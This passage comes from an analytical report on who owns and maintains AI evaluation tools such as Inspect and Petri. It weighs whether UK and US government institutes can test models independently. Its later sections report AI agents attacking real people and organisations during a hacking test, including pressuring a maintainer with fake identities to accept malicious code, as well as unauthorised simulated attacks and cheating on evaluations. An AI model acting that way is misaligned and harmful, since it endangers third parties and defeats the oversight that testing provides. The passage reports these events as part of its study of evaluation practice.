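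| NCSA web server | None (public domain) | One programmer, then users | US public funds | None | Users built Apache from their own fixes |
| CVE list | MITRE holds the trademark | MITRE and more than 530 other organisations supply entries | CISA, by renewable contract | None as such, but software companies number their own flaws | CISA extended the contract hours before it ran out |

When a tool needed help, its owner did not always provide it, and donors or users sometimes had to. Dioptra's history has been the least eventful, though that may be partly because few outsiders depend on it.

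### The argument for government ownership

Sunak's complaint in 2023 about companies marking their own homework fits an argument with three premises:

1. Whoever builds a test can shape its result.
2. AI companies gain when their models get good results.
3. A government body does not.

If all three are true, a test tool should be more trustworthy when a government owns it.

The first premise holds up well. Repairs to Inspect's scorers can change scores by several points even when nobody is trying to favour a model, and someone who was trying could use less visible methods. But the organisation that owns a tool often isn't the one that builds it. AISI owns Inspect Evals, for example, but another organisation maintains it. As the owner, AISI has the final decision on which changes are accepted, but that is only useful if its staff examine them.

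The second premise is true of most safety tests, but companies don't all have the same interests. A company that sells a model to security firms may want a high score on a hacking test, even though that score could lead a government to restrict the model. Companies that share a framework also have reason to catch a rival favouring its own models, which gives some protection if they check for it.

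The third premise is the weakest, because governments can gain from test results in several ways.

### National industries

Governments want their own AI industries to succeed, and some officials use test results to promote them. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 tests. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. But CAISI declined to endorse any model and acknowledged limitations in its methods, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

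The choice of questions also mattered. CAISI measured how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is reasonable to check in a Chinese model, but NIST's key findings include no matching measure for official American narratives. CAISI's instructions also make it hard to treat the centre as neutral between countries. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's tasks include working with another part of NIST to ensure American "dominance of international AI standards".

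AISI has less obvious reasons to favour American models, but it worked with CAISI in July 2026 to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model well behind the best American ones. In ExploitBench, one of the tests, a model must turn 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the leading models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. A model that fails 41 times out of 41 probably has a true success rate below about 7%, so luck is not a good explanation for the gap.

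Outsiders can check much of this. Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench and made it public, and Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days. With both, a sceptic in Beijing could repeat the test. The institutes also reported that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

Their finding about safeguards is harder to interpret. They reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but they tested the American models with safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full ability. The assessment gives no figure for how often the American safeguards would have stopped such attempts.

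AISI has published results unfavorable to American companies. According to AISI's list of its work, it found in 2026 that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Agreements with AI companies

AISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. The government also wants more from these companies than access for testing. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI priority access to Google DeepMind's most advanced models. It also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" service, a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum and support for automated laboratories. The agreement runs for 36 months and is not legally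 binding.

AISI signed a separate research agreement with Google DeepMind at the same time. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data and ideas, joint publications and work on monitoring models' reasoning. For *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, Kahn (2025) asked the company whether AISI could stay objective about a partner. William Isaac, the company's director of responsibility, did not answer directly. He said the research was separate from the two sides' other dealings, concerned future questions rather than current models, and involved no payment. The ministry's memorandum also states that taking part will not help or harm Google when it bids for government contracts.

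Microsoft has agreements with both institutes. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers methods for testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. The American agreement relates more directly to the tools because it includes jointly developing frameworks and datasets, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

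AISI's published findings are better evidence of its independence than assurances are. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, although OpenAI is one of the companies that work with it voluntarily. It had also found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. These reports show that a company's cooperation does not always stop AISI from publishing unfavourable findings, but outsiders can't know how many findings AISI chose not to publish or how many tests a company persuaded it not to run.

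### Changes of policy

A new minister can change an institute's priorities without changing its software. AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". In the same announcement, the government ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, created a team on criminal misuse and publicised a new agreement with Anthropic.

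Critics saw a change of direction. An article by Meyer (2025) ran under the headline *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, and AI Now (2025), a research institute, objected to the turn towards defence and national security.

The change was probably smaller than that. In May 2024, long before it was renamed, AISI was already testing models for hacking, chemical and biological knowledge, the ability to act as agents and the strength of their safeguards. It did not list bias among those subjects. It also continued some social research after the change, including a study of whether chatbots misinform voters. But a letter from Kyle (2025) to a parliamentary committee shows that a minister can steer the institute directly. He wrote that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. This broadened AISI's work, but a minister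 could also use a later instruction to narrow it.

Ministers have less control over how others use Inspect. A university can still use it to test for bias, although AISI has little reason to fix features that only such users need.

The American government has intervened more forcefully. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal of the centre's director in April 2026 partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. It also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. That month Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish the research where possible. He noted that a presidential order had called for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability and had let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with companies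 and researchers. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

CAISI did publish assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 in July, but both models are Chinese. Two assessments are too few to show that officials allow reports about foreign models while holding back those about American ones. If they do, the public will get a distorted picture even if every published score is correct. That would not make Inspect's code any less neutral, because CAISI only uses it.

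### An institute's own reputation

A testing institute also has a stake in looking competent. On 28 July 2026 AISI found that agents in one of its hacking tests had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

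AISI had to explain how much of what happened was due to the models and how much to its own decisions. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters. Errors in some instructions also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond the test. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it admitted it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.

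The disclosure counts in AISI's favour, since an institute concerned only with its image could have said less. But AISI investigated itself, called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and presented the discovery as the kind of work it exists to do. It planned an outside review by METR, whose evaluations depend on Inspect. METR knows the technology well, but outsiders could more easily trust a reviewer that doesn't rely on Inspect.

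### What open code lets outsiders check

Defenders of government tools can answer many of these worries by pointing out that anyone can read the code. This argument works well against the fear that AISI might secretly make Inspect favour one company, because rivals could find the change, publish it and run their tests without it.

Open code helps less with decisions made outside the repository. Nobody could have learned from Inspect's public code that AISI had left internet access on in a particular test. The public also cannot rerun a private evaluation or examine a result that officials have withheld. A government could let another institute inspect those materials in confidence, but users would then have to trust the second institute.

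The reply also weakens the argument for government ownership. If open code makes a tool trustworthy, an AI company's open tool should deserve nearly the same trust. Government ownership still matters for decisions that readers of the code cannot make themselves, such as which fixes come first and which settings are standard. It matters most to users who lack the time or skill to check the code.

### How a neutral framework can give a partial picture

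Independence can refer to the tool, the tests or the body that runs the tests. A tool is independent if no interested party can make it treat some models better than others. The tests are independent if nobody chose them to help or hurt a particular model. The body is independent if it can decide what to test and publish the results without permission from anyone who might dislike them.

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why the tool's independence isn't enough. CAISI (2026) ran the agent tests with a standard agent that comes with Inspect. Its published results cover nine tests, and the averages for different groups of these tests give very different impressions.

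| Tests included | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Five tests of science and mathematics | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| Four tests of hacking, programming and abstract reasoning | 62.0% | 49.0% |
| All nine | 76.9% | 72.1% |

An official could use the first row to praise DeepSeek or the second to dismiss it, in either case publishing accurate scores and without changing Inspect's code.

CAISI also gave equal weight to five subjects, so its one test of abstract reasoning counted three times as much as each of its three mathematics tests. Averaging the scores with those weights puts DeepSeek 7.7 points behind Claude instead of 4.8.

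CAISI used a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, and concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier.

CAISI had good answers to a charge of bias. It committed to its set of tests before seeing the results and included private ones that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to make sure it was running the model properly. Committing in advance stops a tester from dropping inconvenient results, but the tester can still pick subjects in which a foreign model is likely to do badly. Hacking and programming are, however, natural subjects for a body concerned with security, and DeepSeek had at least as strong a motive to choose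 flattering tests. Readers can partly allow for both organizations' choices by looking at the scores for each test before the overall ranking.

### Who could carry on

A tool with no conflicts of interest can still fail if the office behind it closes. Dioptra relies entirely on NIST and is protected mainly by the agency's age and size. Singapore's tools rely on IMDA, and the CVE list still relies on CISA, although Europe now shares some of the supervision.

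Inspect Evals now spreads some of the risk among the authors in its register. Losing one author affects one evaluation, but many authors may lose interest at different times.

Inspect's users depend on both AISI and Meridian surviving, unless each can do the other's work. AISI has been building ties with other governments that might one day share the work. In May 2026 it announced an agreement with Australia's institute on good practice and research findings, and in June a joint statement with Germany. AISI's summaries of the agreement and the statement do not mention engineers for Inspect.

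Anthropic's transfer of Petri addressed a conflict of interest, but it left Petri's users relying on Meridian, as many of Inspect's users already did. Outsiders can easily lose track of who is responsible for each tool. For example, in early 2026 AISI described Scout as "our" tool, although Meridian maintains it.

Concentrating tools in one nonprofit can make a laboratory less likely to lose at least one tool but more likely to lose them all at once. Suppose a laboratory needs two tools from two organisations, each with an independent 10% chance of closing in a given year. It has a 19% chance of losing at least one tool but only a 1% chance of losing both. If one organisation with the same 10% chance of closing maintains both tools, the chance of losing anything falls to 10%, but the laboratory would lose both tools if that organisation closed.

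Meridian could reduce this risk by publishing its funding and giving people at another organisation the knowledge and permission to release its software. Petri already has part of that protection because AISI's Red Team works on it. If Meridian closed, the Red Team would be the obvious group to take over Petri. Petri's users would then depend on AISI, as Inspect's users already do.
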